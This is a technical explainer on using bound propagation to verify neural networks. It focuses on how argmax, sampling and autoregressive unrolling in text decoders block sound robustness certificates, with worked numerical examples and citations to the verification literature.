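# Bound propagation through text decoders: the obstacles of argmax, sampling and autoregressive unrolling

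## How does bound propagation verify a classifier through a generative decoder?

Bound propagation is a family of methods for proving that a neural network has a given property on every input in some region. A region usually contains infinitely many points, so testing them all is impossible. Bound propagation instead starts with lower and upper limits on the inputs and computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot cross. If the limits on the last layer are tight enough, they prove the property for the whole region.

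Researchers developed bound propagation mainly for image classifiers, usually to verify that no small change to the pixels changes the label. They later extended it to pairs of networks, in which a decoder turns a short vector of numbers into an image and a classifier labels the image. The calculation runs through both networks without interruption. A text decoder, such as the one that writes a chatbot's replies, also starts from vectors, but it produces a series of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which interrupts the calculation.

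### Soundness, completeness and precision

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if it certifies every true claim, given enough time. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) describe the popular methods based on linear programming as sound but incomplete. In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) explain that a complete verifier determines whether a property holds, while an incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown".

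Verifiers that sometimes answer "unknown" are useful because exact verification can take too long. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that finding the smallest input change that flips a label is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (defined below). They note that Reluplex, a complete solver, could need several hours for one example on a network of 300 neurons. Their own incomplete method, CROWN, bounds a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

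The important difference between sound methods is precision, or how closely the computed bounds fit the values the network can take. Loose bounds cause false alarms, in which the method fails to certify a claim even though no counterexample exists. One remedy is to split the input region into smaller pieces and prove the claim on each, which takes longer.

Soundness proofs normally assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) observe that two earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, lose their soundness guarantee under rounding. They built their verifier, DeepPoly, to stay sound in floating-point arithmetic.

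### A box through a small network

Singh and colleagues explain DeepPoly on a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1]. The first linear layer computes

a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each value. The lower limit of a sum is the sum of the lower limits, and likewise for the upper. When an input is multiplied by a negative weight, its upper limit gives the lower limit of the product, and vice versa. So a and b both lie in [−2, 2].

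The next step is a ReLU, the function max(0, x). It never decreases as x increases, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the output interval. So p = max(0, a) and q = max(0, b) each lie in [0, 2]. The following layer computes s = p + q, and interval arithmetic gives s the range [0, 4].

The true range is [0, 2]. For p to reach 2, both inputs must equal 1, which makes b and q both 0. Interval arithmetic ignores the dependence between p and q, so it adds two worst cases that no single input can produce. In a deep network, this slack builds up with each layer.

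Linear relaxation keeps part of the link. Each neuron gets two straight lines in place of two numbers, one that stays below the activation function and one that stays above it. For a ReLU whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u):

λx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), for any λ between 0 and 1.

The proof has two cases. For negative x, the middle term is 0, the left side is at most 0 and the right side is at least 0. For positive x, the left side is at most x, and the right-hand inequality reduces to −lx ≤ −lu, which holds because x ≤ u. If the input interval does not straddle zero, the ReLU is either the identity or constantly zero on it and needs no relaxation. A small region is therefore easier to verify, because its limits start closer together and fewer neurons have input intervals that straddle zero.

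In the example, the upper lines are p ≤ a/2 + 1 and q ≤ b/2 + 1. Adding them gives s ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2. Substituting the definitions of a and b cancels the x₂ terms and leaves s ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The limit drops from 4 to 3 because the method inserts numbers only after it has worked back to the inputs. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per neuron, with λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever encloses less area, because keeping two could make the number of combinations to carry through the substitution grow exponentially.

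CROWN works on the same principle and extends it to other activation functions, among them the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. Once every activation has its two lines, the whole network lies between two linear functions of the input. The worst case of a linear function over a box has a closed form. If the box has centre x₀ and radius ε, and the upper function has slopes Λ and constant term k, the upper limit is

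Λ·x₀ + k + ε(|Λ₁| + |Λ₂| + …).

For s above, the slopes are (1, 0), the centre is 0, the constant is 2 and the radius is 1, which again gives 3.

The remaining layers of the example compute d = p − q, apply ReLUs to s and d, and return two scores, o₁ = max(0, s) + max(0, d) + 1 and o₂ = max(0, d). The claim to verify is that o₁ exceeds o₂ on the whole input box, so that the network always picks the first label.

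| Quantity | True range | Intervals | Linear bounds, substituted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [0, 3] |
| o₁ − o₂ | [1, 3] | [−1, 7] | [1, 4] |

Interval arithmetic bounds the two scores separately and then subtracts, which gives a negative lower limit and a false alarm. Even the DeepPoly limits on the separate scores, [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], overlap, so they can't prove which score is higher. The proof succeeds when the method treats the difference o₁ − o₂ as one more linear layer and substitutes it back, because the shared term max(0, d) then cancels. Bounding the difference between competing scores, rather than each score alone, matters just as much for a text decoder's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens.

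### Adding a decoder in front of the classifier

A small box around a photograph's pixel values captures faint noise but not a turning head or a new mustache, which change thousands of pixels by large, coordinated amounts. A generative decoder can represent these changes. It maps a latent vector, often with only a few dozen entries, to a full image, and nearby latent vectors usually decode to images that differ in some way people can name.

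The composed problem has three parts: a latent region Z (a box, ball or line segment of latent vectors), a decoder D and a classifier C. The claim is that every decoded output receives the same label t:

C_t(D(z)) − C_j(D(z)) > 0 for every z in Z and every other label j.

Since D and C are both neural networks, their composition is also a neural network, and bound propagation applies to it unchanged. A verifier can also work in two stages, first finding a set that contains every decoded image and then proving the label on that set. Either way, any looseness in the decoder's bounds carries over into the classifier's bounds. The classifier ends in an argmax, which picks the highest score, but no layer follows it, so the verifier can check the signs of the score differences instead of propagating bounds through the argmax.

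A successful proof shows that the classifier and the decoder agree, even if neither is reliable. If the decoder is reliable, the proof also shows that the classifier is robust to the change in question, and if the classifier is reliable, the proof shows that the decoder generates what it should.

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) considers the case where Z is a line segment between the encodings of two images. It first explains why the usual relaxations work poorly here. Boxes and the shapes that linear bounds describe are convex, so any such shape that contains two images also contains every blend of them. The decoded images along the segment form a bent curve in pixel space, and any convex set containing that curve also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of its two ends. If one end is a head facing left and the other a head facing right, this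 average is a meaningless overlay of the two. The classifier may give the overlay any label, so the proof can fail because of an image the decoder never produces.

Their verifier, ApproxLine, tracks the curve itself for as long as that is computationally feasible. A linear layer maps a segment to another segment, so ApproxLine only needs to map the two endpoints. A ReLU bends a segment wherever one of its coordinates crosses zero, so ApproxLine cuts the segment into straight pieces at those points. Doing this at every layer is exact, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, and Mirman and colleagues expect better decoders to produce more of them. Before some layers, ApproxLine therefore replaces short pieces that lie close together with one box, which it propagates by interval arithmetic. The box contains all the pieces it replaced, so the method stays sound but loses some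 precision.

The paper's worked example starts with a chain of four line segments in the plane, through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). These represent 20, 20, 20 and 40 percent of the latent segment, respectively. The ReLU splits the first and third where the first coordinate crosses zero, which makes six pieces. ApproxLine then covers the first five with the box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5) and assigns it their combined share of 60 percent. After the last linear layer, the desired label scores highest everywhere in the box but not on all of the remaining segment, so the claim that every decoded output gets the desired label is false. The analysis still proves that at least 60 percent of the latent segment decodes to outputs with that label.

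The main experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector 24,676. On 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, ApproxLine bounded the average share of the segment on which the attributes stay the same. The upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and the computation took under 30 seconds. Exact tracking often ran out of GPU memory. Random testing often hit the 60-second time limit, and even when it finished, its results held with only 99.99 percent confidence.

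Mirman and colleagues also proved claims about entire segments. When the decoder turned a head from one side to the other, 32 of the 40 attributes provably kept their value at every intermediate angle. When it added a mustache, 30 of the 40 did. Unsurprisingly, "no beard" was one of the failures, and the verifier bounded the share of the segment with the correct answer between 0.83522 and 0.83528. Two convex methods tried on handwritten digits with a decoder of the same size proved nothing on any of 100 pairs.

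That last result depends on the length of the segments, which joined two different pictures. Convex methods are useful on small latent regions. Dathathri and colleagues used semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding kind of convex optimisation, to verify a decoder for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The decoder came from a variational autoencoder (a pair of networks trained to compress images into latent vectors and rebuild them). The three conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) ≤ 0 together describe y = max(0, x) exactly. Linear methods cannot express the third condition because it is quadratic, but a semidefinite program can include a relaxed form of it.

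The latent regions were boxes around the encoding of a digit, with side lengths measured in standard deviations of the encoder's output. The property to verify was that the decoded image stays within a fixed squared distance of the original, so the experiment didn't use a classifier. The threshold was the median distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Interval arithmetic could verify half of the test digits up to a radius of about 0.01, and semidefinite programming could do so up to about 0.5.

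Later work on images includes GenProve, the successor to ApproxLine, which Mirman, Hägele and colleagues published in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021). *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) treats many kinds of visible image change as directions in a generator's latent space, and identifies two properties that make the space suitable for certification, independence and continuity.

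Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) worked with planned routes instead of images. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, they searched for latent boxes from which a generator produces only routes that obey a rule, such as keeping clear of walls. In a U-shaped maze, 8 percent of the routes from one unmodified generator obeyed the rule, and all of them did when they restricted the generator to the certified boxes. Interval arithmetic gave bounds too loose to be useful, so they used CROWN.

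They also certified diffusion models, which start from noise and pass it repeatedly through a network, feeding each output back in as the next input. Two of their choices are relevant to text. They removed the random noise that such a model normally adds at each pass, because verification was not feasible with it, and they limited the model to six passes. One round of verification still took about two hours, compared with two minutes for the single-pass generator. Bound propagation is therefore slow when a network's output is fed back into it, but it still works as long as the values fed back are continuous.

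### How a text decoder runs

A text decoder may also start from a latent vector z, such as an autoencoder's code for a whole sentence or the vectors that represent a prompt. It then uses z in a loop. The tokens chosen so far form the prefix, which initially contains only a start marker.

1. The decoder looks up each token of the prefix in a table with one row per token in its vocabulary. The row is a vector, the token's embedding.
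2. A network combines these embeddings with z. A recurrent network does so by updating a single state vector one token at a time. A transformer relates all the positions to one another at once, by an operation called attention.
3. A final linear layer produces the logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, which commonly has tens of thousands of entries.
4. A rule chooses one token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, the argmax. Sampling converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random.
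5. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the loop returns to step 1, until the decoder chooses an end marker or reaches a length limit.

With y_i for the i-th token and ℓ_v for the logit of token v, greedy decoding is

y_i = argmax over v of ℓ_v(z, y₁, …, y_{i−1}).

Autoregressive unrolling means running this loop for a whole text. A verifier treats the unrolled loop as a chain of copies of the same network, one per token, with a token choice between each copy and the next.

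### Bounds through attention

In a transformer, every operation in steps 2 and 3 is continuous, so a small enough change in the inputs causes only a small change in the logits. Sound bounds therefore exist, but how precise they are remains open.

Attention at one position works as follows. The network computes a query vector for that position, and a key vector and a value vector for each of the K positions it may draw on. The inner product of the query with key j, divided by a constant, gives an attention score s_j. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one,

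w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)),

and the output is the average of the value vectors under these weights. The inner product multiplies two uncertain numbers. Its limits are still easy to find, because the smallest and largest product of two intervals always occur at their endpoints, which leaves four products to compare.

The softmax is harder because every weight w_j depends on all the scores. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one version of the problem exactly. It finds the minimum of c₁w₁ + … + c_K w_K when each score can vary freely within an interval supplied by the earlier layers, and the later layers have been reduced to a fixed coefficient c_j for each position.

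If every score except s_j is fixed, the expression has the form (cy + A)/(y + D), where y = exp(s_j) and A and D do not depend on y. Its derivative has the same sign as cD − A, which does not depend on y. The expression is therefore monotonic in s_j, so moving s_j to one of the two ends of its interval does not increase it. Repeating this for each score shows that the minimum is reached at a corner of the box.

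A box has 2^K corners, too many to check for a long text, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that checking K + 1 is enough. At the minimum, the scores with the smallest coefficients are at their upper limits and the rest are at their lower limits. Only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown, and once the positions are sorted by coefficient, there are K + 1 places it could be.

An example with three positions shows the gain. Let the coefficients be 0, 1 and 2, and let each exp(s_j) lie between 1 and 2. The four candidates are (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1), (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 2), with values 1, 0.75, 0.8 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.75. Bounding each weight separately, between 0.2 and 0.5, gives a lower bound of 0.6, which is sound but loose because it combines weights that cannot sum to one.

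The difference can be large in a verifier. The experiments used small transformers that treat patches of an image as tokens. On MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with 16 patches and pixel changes of up to 0.03, ordinary CROWN certified 20.3 percent of the correctly classified images. The exact softmax step raised this to 77.8 percent. With all ten digits and pixel changes of up to 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3 to 12.9 percent.

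Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give tighter bounds from the same information, the coefficients and one separate interval per score. Tighter bounds would have to use the links between scores, which separate intervals discard. Their models had a single attention block, whereas a working text decoder stacks dozens and adds normalisation layers between them. In a test on synthetic attention problems, the certified share fell from 18 percent with 4 positions to zero with 32 or more, although the exact step still gave the tightest bounds at every length. Imprecise bounds are therefore a serious practical problem in a full-size text decoder, although limits on the latent vector still yield valid limits on the logits of the first token.

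### Where the chain breaks

Text decoders depart from the image pipeline at step 4. In the image pipeline, the classifier receives the numbers the decoder computed, and a slightly different latent vector gives slightly different numbers. In a text decoder, the logits determine which row of the embedding table comes next, and the rows are isolated points. If the two highest logits are 3.00 and 2.99, a tiny change in the latent vector can reverse their order, and the next step then starts from a different embedding. Casadio and colleagues describe the same contrast for classifiers that take text as input. Image verification can treat every point of the input space as a valid image, but sentences are discrete, and most vectors between their embeddings correspond to no sentence.

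The first obstacle is argmax, because intervals on the logits give only a list of tokens that might have the highest logit, not an interval on the chosen token. The second is sampling, which lets a single latent vector produce several outputs, so "every decoded output receives the same label" may have to cover texts that the decoder would almost never generate. The third is autoregressive unrolling. Each token that might have been chosen gives a different prefix, and each prefix gives different logits, so uncertainty about one early token carries through the rest of the text before a classifier can label any of it.

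## Can a sound bound pass through an argmax?

The embedding that a greedy decoder feeds into its next step cannot vary gradually with the logits, but a verifier can still compute a set that must contain it. How much the verifier can prove depends on how it compares the logits and which region it passes to the next step.

### Flat pieces and jumps

Where token v has the unique highest logit, the output is v's embedding. The function is constant across that region of logit space, so its slope is zero. The regions for different tokens meet where two or more logits tie for first place, and the output jumps from one embedding to another at these boundaries.

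Many robustness proofs rely on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L × d. No finite L works for an argmax followed by an embedding lookup. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A with embedding (1, 1) and B with embedding (−1, −1), which are 2√2 apart. For any t > 0, the logits (t, 0) select A and the logits (−t, 0) select B. These logits are only 2t apart, so L would have to be at least √2/t, which is about 141 for t = 0.01 and grows without limit as t approaches 0.

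The margin between the top two logits measures how far away the nearest tie is. If every logit changes by less than half the margin, the top logit falls by less than half the margin and every other logit rises by less than half, so the argmax stays the same. The zero slope inside each piece doesn't measure the distance to a tie, so it can't replace a Lipschitz constant.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition. Let w be the leading token and let Δ_v be the change in token v's logit. Setting ties aside, the choice changes if and only if some rival v satisfies

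Δ_v − Δ_w > ℓ_w − ℓ_v.

Only the difference between the changes to the two logits matters, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the argmax the same, even though 10 is far more than the half-margin rule allows.

### The candidate set

Suppose that bound propagation has produced a lower limit l_v and an upper limit u_v for the logit of every token v. The candidate set contains each token i for which

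u_i ≥ the largest l_j of any token j.

This rule is sound. If token i has the highest logit at some point of the latent region, then ℓ_i ≥ ℓ_j for every j at that point. Since u_i ≥ ℓ_i and ℓ_j ≥ l_j, we have u_i ≥ l_j for every j, so the rule keeps i.

Take three tokens with these limits:

| Token | Lower limit | Upper limit | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.6 | yes |
| B | 1.8 | 2.3 | yes |
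| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | no |

Token A has the largest lower limit, 2.0. B can reach 2.3, so it stays in the set of possible choices. C can reach only 0.9, so the decoder never chooses it in the region. The set is never empty, because the token with the largest lower limit always stays in it. If only that token remains, the verifier has proved that the decoder chooses it throughout the region.

Researchers have used rules of this kind to verify controllers that choose from a short list of actions. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studies a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks score five manoeuvres, and the system takes the one with the lowest score. The verifier bounds the scores, returns every manoeuvre that might score lowest, and combines these manoeuvres with bounds on the motion of the two aircraft.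 The paper proves that this procedure never misses a reachable state. After about 12 days of computation, the verifier had proved the system safe for 90.3 percent of the possible initial encounters. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) places an image generator in front of the controller, divides the possible states into cells, and uses a verifier to find the set of actions possible in each cell.

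A text decoder chooses from a much longer list. *CSV-Decode* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists vocabularies from 32,000 tokens for Microsoft's Phi-3 to 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2. The candidate rule still takes little compute at this size, since it needs only one pass to find the largest lower limit and another to compare it with the upper limits.

CSV-Decode itself uses upper limits on logits to speed up ordinary text generation. It sorts the rows of the decoder's output matrix into groups of similar rows in advance. For a hidden vector h, no logit in a group can exceed

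μ·h + R‖h‖ + b,

where μ is the average row of the group, R is the largest distance from any of its rows to μ, and b is its largest bias. If this ceiling lies below a logit that the decoder has already computed, the decoder can skip the whole group and still find the true argmax. Liu and colleagues report that generation runs two to three times faster. Their ceiling applies to a single h, so a verifier would need its maximum over every h that the latent region can produce.

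### The region passed to the next step

When the candidates are A and B, the next input is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Bound propagation normally works on connected regions, so the obvious approach is to cover both points with one region. Their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains both, is the line segment between them. The smallest box that contains both is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1].

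Suppose a unit in the next copy of the network computes 1 − |x₁|, where x₁ is the first coordinate of the embedding. Two ReLUs are enough to build it, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The unit is 0 for both tokens but 1 at (0, 0), the midpoint of the segment. A verifier that checks whether the unit stays below 0.5 over the convex hull will therefore raise a false alarm, even if it analyses the rest of the network exactly.

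A box can cause false alarms that the convex hull avoids, because the box includes the corner (1, −1), which is neither an embedding nor a blend of the two embeddings. The table shows the effect on a second unit, |x₁ − x₂|.

| Region | Range of 1 − \|x₁\| | Range of \|x₁ − x₂\| |
|---|---|---|
| The two embeddings | 0 only | 0 only |
| Convex hull (segment) | [0, 1] | 0 only |
| Bounding box (square) | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |

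Convex regions cause the same problem for text that Mirman and colleagues met with images, where a convex region around two photographs also contains their overlay. They could follow the curve of decoded images between the two ends, but no such curve connects two tokens. A certificate for a whole ball or box of embedding vectors can be valid, but the vectors it covers may not correspond to any text.

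Merging the candidates later helps. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) does this for classifiers whose input text may contain substituted words or characters. It passes each substituted input through the first layer separately and then records each neuron's smallest and largest values, so it never has to construct the convex hull of the inputs. In the example above, a first layer that computes x₁ − x₂ gives 0 for both tokens, so the false alarm from the box disappears.

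The unit 1 − |x₁| is harder. Its two ReLUs, r = max(0, x₁) and s = max(0, −x₁), output (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. If r and s are bounded by separate intervals, 1 − r − s can be anywhere in [−1, 1], so the false alarm remains. But r + s = 1 everywhere on the segment between the two output pairs, so the unit is exactly 0 there. A convex hull taken after the ReLUs therefore proves the claim that a convex hull of the embeddings could not. A verifier can also analyse the two tokens as separate cases and never merge them, but the number of cases can multiply at every later step.

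### Bounding the difference between two logits

Often the best remedy is to show that B was never a real candidate. Bounding the difference between the two logits can do this, as it did for the two scores in the DeepPoly example. Suppose that the last hidden layer has a single neuron h, which ranges over [−1, 1], and that

ℓ_A = 2.3 + 0.3h and ℓ_B = 2.05 + 0.25h.

These formulas give exactly the intervals in the example, [2.0, 2.6] and [1.8, 2.3]. Subtracting the intervals puts ℓ_A − ℓ_B in [−0.3, 0.8], which leaves open that B wins. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.25 + 0.05h, which lies in [0.2, 0.3], so A always wins and B can be removed from the candidate set. ℓ_B reaches 2.3 only when h = 1, and ℓ_A is then 2.6.

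The general version appears in Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They merge the last linear layer with the comparison it feeds. If hidden neuron k has centre μ_k and radius r_k, and w_A and w_B are the weight rows of the two tokens, the lower limit on ℓ_A − ℓ_B is the difference at the centre minus

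|w_A1 − w_B1| r₁ + |w_A2 − w_B2| r₂ + …

With separate intervals, each factor |w_Ak − w_Bk| becomes |w_Ak| + |w_Bk|, which is never smaller. In the example, bounding the logit difference directly reduces the amount subtracted from 0.55 to 0.05. The reduction is largest for tokens with similar weight rows, which also tend to have similar logits and so are the hardest to separate by intervals.

The tightest possible upper bounds on the logit differences determine whether a decoder picks the same single token across a whole box of inputs. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) proves that a continuous classifier picks label t as the unique winner throughout a box if and only if the tightest upper bound on ℓ_i − ℓ_t is negative for every other label i. The result also applies to one decoding step, because the logits are a continuous function of the latent vector.

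Pairwise comparisons do not settle which tokens belong in a larger candidate set. Let h again range over [−1, 1], and let three logits be h, −h and the constant −0.1. The third logit exceeds the first when h is below −0.1 and exceeds the second when h is above 0.1, so no pairwise comparison rules out the third token. Yet either h or −h is always at least 0, so the third token never has the highest logit.

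Decision theorists study the same distinctions when comparing options whose expected values depend on an uncertain probability model. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) defines three criteria. Interval dominance compares the ranges of expected values, as the candidate rule does with logits. Maximality removes an option if a single alternative is better under every model, which corresponds to comparing logits in pairs. E-admissibility keeps only options that are best under at least one model, which corresponds to the exact set of tokens the decoder can choose. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019) notes that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option survives interval dominance.

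This ordering suggests filtering with interval dominance before running the slower tests, as *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) recommends. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens has about 33 billion pairs, but if the bounds are reasonably tight, a verifier can discard most tokens by their separate intervals and compute differences only among the few that remain.

### Loose bounds and real ties

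A step can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different response.

The method may be unsound, which in the terms of *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) means that the output region of some rule leaves out a value the function can produce. A rule that follows only the token chosen at the centre of the latent region fails in this way whenever another token can win elsewhere in the region, and so does a rule that treats the zero slope of the argmax as proof that nothing changes. Any certificate that rests on such a rule is worthless, and more computation will not repair it. A verifier needs a sound rule for every operation in the network, and *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) addresses how to check these rules automatically.

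The bounds may be loose. In the example with ℓ_B = 2.05 + 0.25h, the decoder always chooses A, but separate intervals fail to prove it. Tighter bounds prove it. The verifier can also cut the range of h into three equal pieces, and then even separate intervals rule out B on each piece.

The claim may instead be false. If ℓ_A remains 2.3 + 0.3h but the sign in the other formula is reversed, so that ℓ_B = 2.05 − 0.25h, the separate intervals are still [2.0, 2.6] and [1.8, 2.3]. The difference ℓ_A − ℓ_B is now 0.25 + 0.55h, which is zero at h = −5/11, or about −0.45. Below that point the decoder chooses B, so no sound method can certify that it always chooses A, however precise its bounds are.

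We can't tell from a failed proof alone whether the bounds were too loose or the claim was false. Xie and Alanwar (2026) make this point about their own tool for control systems in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. Showing that a claim is false requires a counterexample, such as h = −1 in the reversed example, where B scores 2.3 and A scores 2.0.

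When the tie is real, splitting cannot eliminate it. In the reversed example, the verifier can prove that the decoder chooses B for h between −1 and −0.5 and A for h between −0.4 and 1, which leaves 5 percent of the range undecided. Further splitting can make the undecided part arbitrarily small, but some piece always contains the tie, and on that piece the next input is still one of two embeddings 2√2 apart. With a continuous layer, a smaller input region would eventually give a smaller output region.

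Any latent box, ball or segment that yields more than one first token contains a real tie. A straight line inside the region can join a latent vector where token A has the highest logit to one where token B does. The choice must change somewhere along that line, and because the logits are continuous, the highest two are equal at that point. A decoder that can produce different texts from one such region therefore always has a tie inside it.

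At a tie, the choice depends on the software, which may, for example, take the token that comes first in the vocabulary. This would hardly matter in exact arithmetic, but computers store logits with limited precision, which makes exact ties fairly common. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) measured the margins of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in a 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 lie 0.125 apart. The median margin was 3.12, but the two highest stored logits were exactly equal at 1.5 percent of 18,689 positions.

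Khan and Kumar R then ran the model in ways that are mathematically identical but round differently. Decoding four prompts together instead of one at a time changed 104 of 150 outputs. Across three such variants, they found 296 first differences, 39.2 percent of them at exact ties and none at a margin above 0.375. Similarly, when Du and colleagues ran the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama in two 16-bit formats, the outputs differed on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of those 59 cases, the leading logits were exactly tied. A proof about the decoder in exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the decoder as it runs, unless the verifier widens its bounds to cover rounding.

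A real tie makes it false that the token never changes, but a weaker claim may still hold. In the reversed example, the decoder still never chooses C, and 1 − |x₁| is still always 0. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) uses a weaker claim of this kind to certify systems that read text from photographs. One type of system assigns a label to each of a series of frames, then merges repeated labels and deletes blanks. For each frame, STR-Cert uses bounds on logit differences to rule out labels that must score below the original one, and keeps the rest. It certifies the text if every combination of the remaining labels reduces to the same word, but not if any frame has more than three labels left. This works because the labels are not fed into later frames, whereas a decoder's tokens are fed into later steps.

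### Why training relaxations prove nothing about the decoder

The argmax is also a problem in training, because gradient descent cannot learn from a slope of zero. Two common workarounds, the Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through gradient, make the decoder easier to optimise, but neither produces a set guaranteed to contain the decoder's output.

The Gumbel-softmax replaces the chosen token with a weighted mixture of all tokens. It adds random noise to the logits, divides them by a temperature τ and applies the softmax. Leave out the noise and take only tokens A and B. The mixed embedding then has first coordinate

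x₁ = tanh((ℓ_A − ℓ_B)/(2τ)).

With logits of 3.00 and 2.99 and τ = 1, x₁ is 0.005, so the unit 1 − |x₁| is 0.995. The real decoder selects A, for which the unit is 0.

A verifier can propagate sound bounds through this mixture, since the softmax is continuous, but the resulting certificate can be false for the real decoder. Suppose ℓ_A and ℓ_B never differ by more than 0.02 in the latent region. At τ = 1, the mixed embedding then satisfies |x₁| ≤ 0.01 throughout the region, so the verifier can certify that |x₁| stays below 0.5. This is true of the network with the softmax mixture, but in the real decoder x₁ is always 1 or −1.

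Lowering the temperature τ brings the mixture closer to the argmax everywhere except near ties. At an exact tie, the mixture is the midpoint for every τ, and the slope there is 1/(2τ), which grows without limit as τ falls. The convex hull of the candidate embeddings is also a relaxation, and it is sound because it contains every embedding the decoder might choose. The Gumbel-softmax instead replaces the chosen embedding with a single point that may be far from it.

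The straight-through gradient keeps the real token in the forward pass, so the outputs are correct, and substitutes an artificial slope only in the backward pass. This slope gives a promising direction for changing the input, but it does not bound what the decoder does on untested inputs.

Such methods are useful for finding counterexamples. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Bunel and colleagues (2019) looked for inputs that make a translation model produce far too much text. Because the input was text, they used the Gumbel-softmax to relax its tokens into mixtures, improved the mixtures by gradient steps and then drew real tokens from them. Some of the resulting translations were 50 times as long as the input. The inputs that produced them are genuine counterexamples because they consist of real tokens, but Wang and colleagues warn that a gradient search can miss counterexamples that exist.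 When their search had less success on an image-captioning model, they could not tell whether the model was robust or the search too weak. To find out, they replaced the gradient search with an exact encoding of the argmax that uses integer variables.

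## When can a whole greedy output be certified by following one sequence?

A stability certificate proves that the decoder outputs the same text for every latent vector in the region. If the decoder provably chooses the same token across the region at each step, only one prefix can arise, so the verifier needs bounds only along the token sequence that the decoder produces at a chosen reference point.

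### Induction along one prefix

Let Z be the latent region and z₀ a point in it, such as its centre. Greedy decoding at z₀ gives the reference output y₁, …, y_T, and the reference prefix at step t is y₁, …, y_{t−1}. Let g_t be the margin at z₀ on this prefix. Let e_t be a limit on how far any logit can move over the region while the prefix stays fixed:

|ℓ_v(z, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) − ℓ_v(z₀, y₁, …, y_{t−1})| ≤ e_t for every token v and every z in Z.

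If g_t > 2e_t at every step from 1 to T, the decoder produces y₁, …, y_T from every z in Z.

The proof is by induction. At step 1, the prefix is just the start marker, which is the same for every z. Now suppose the decoder has output y₁, …, y_{t−1} for every z in Z. It then computes step t on the reference prefix, so the limit e_t applies. Since e_t is less than half the margin, y_t keeps the highest logit for every z in Z, so the decoder outputs y_t and the next step also starts from the reference prefix.

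If y_T is the end marker, the certificate covers the whole text. Otherwise it covers the first T tokens.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² sequences of five tokens, but the verifier needs to examine only five prefixes. It already knows all five from running the decoder at z₀. A transformer can process every position of a known text in one pass, so the verifier can treat the unrolled decoder as an ordinary network with T sets of logits. It only has to check that each argmax stays the same, as with an image classifier, and never has to propagate bounds through an argmax.

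Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, proved this result for a different purpose. They study how a model's output on a fixed text depends on serving conditions, such as the numerical format or the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). Their first-divergence certificate compares two greedy runs from the same prompt, one of which is the reference. If, at every step, the reference run's margin exceeds twice the largest logit difference between the runs, both runs choose the same tokens.

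The proof uses the size of the logit differences, not their cause, so it also applies when the differences come from changing the latent vector instead of the serving conditions. For two runs, one can get e_t by measuring the logits, but a region contains infinitely many latent vectors, so e_t has to come from bound propagation.

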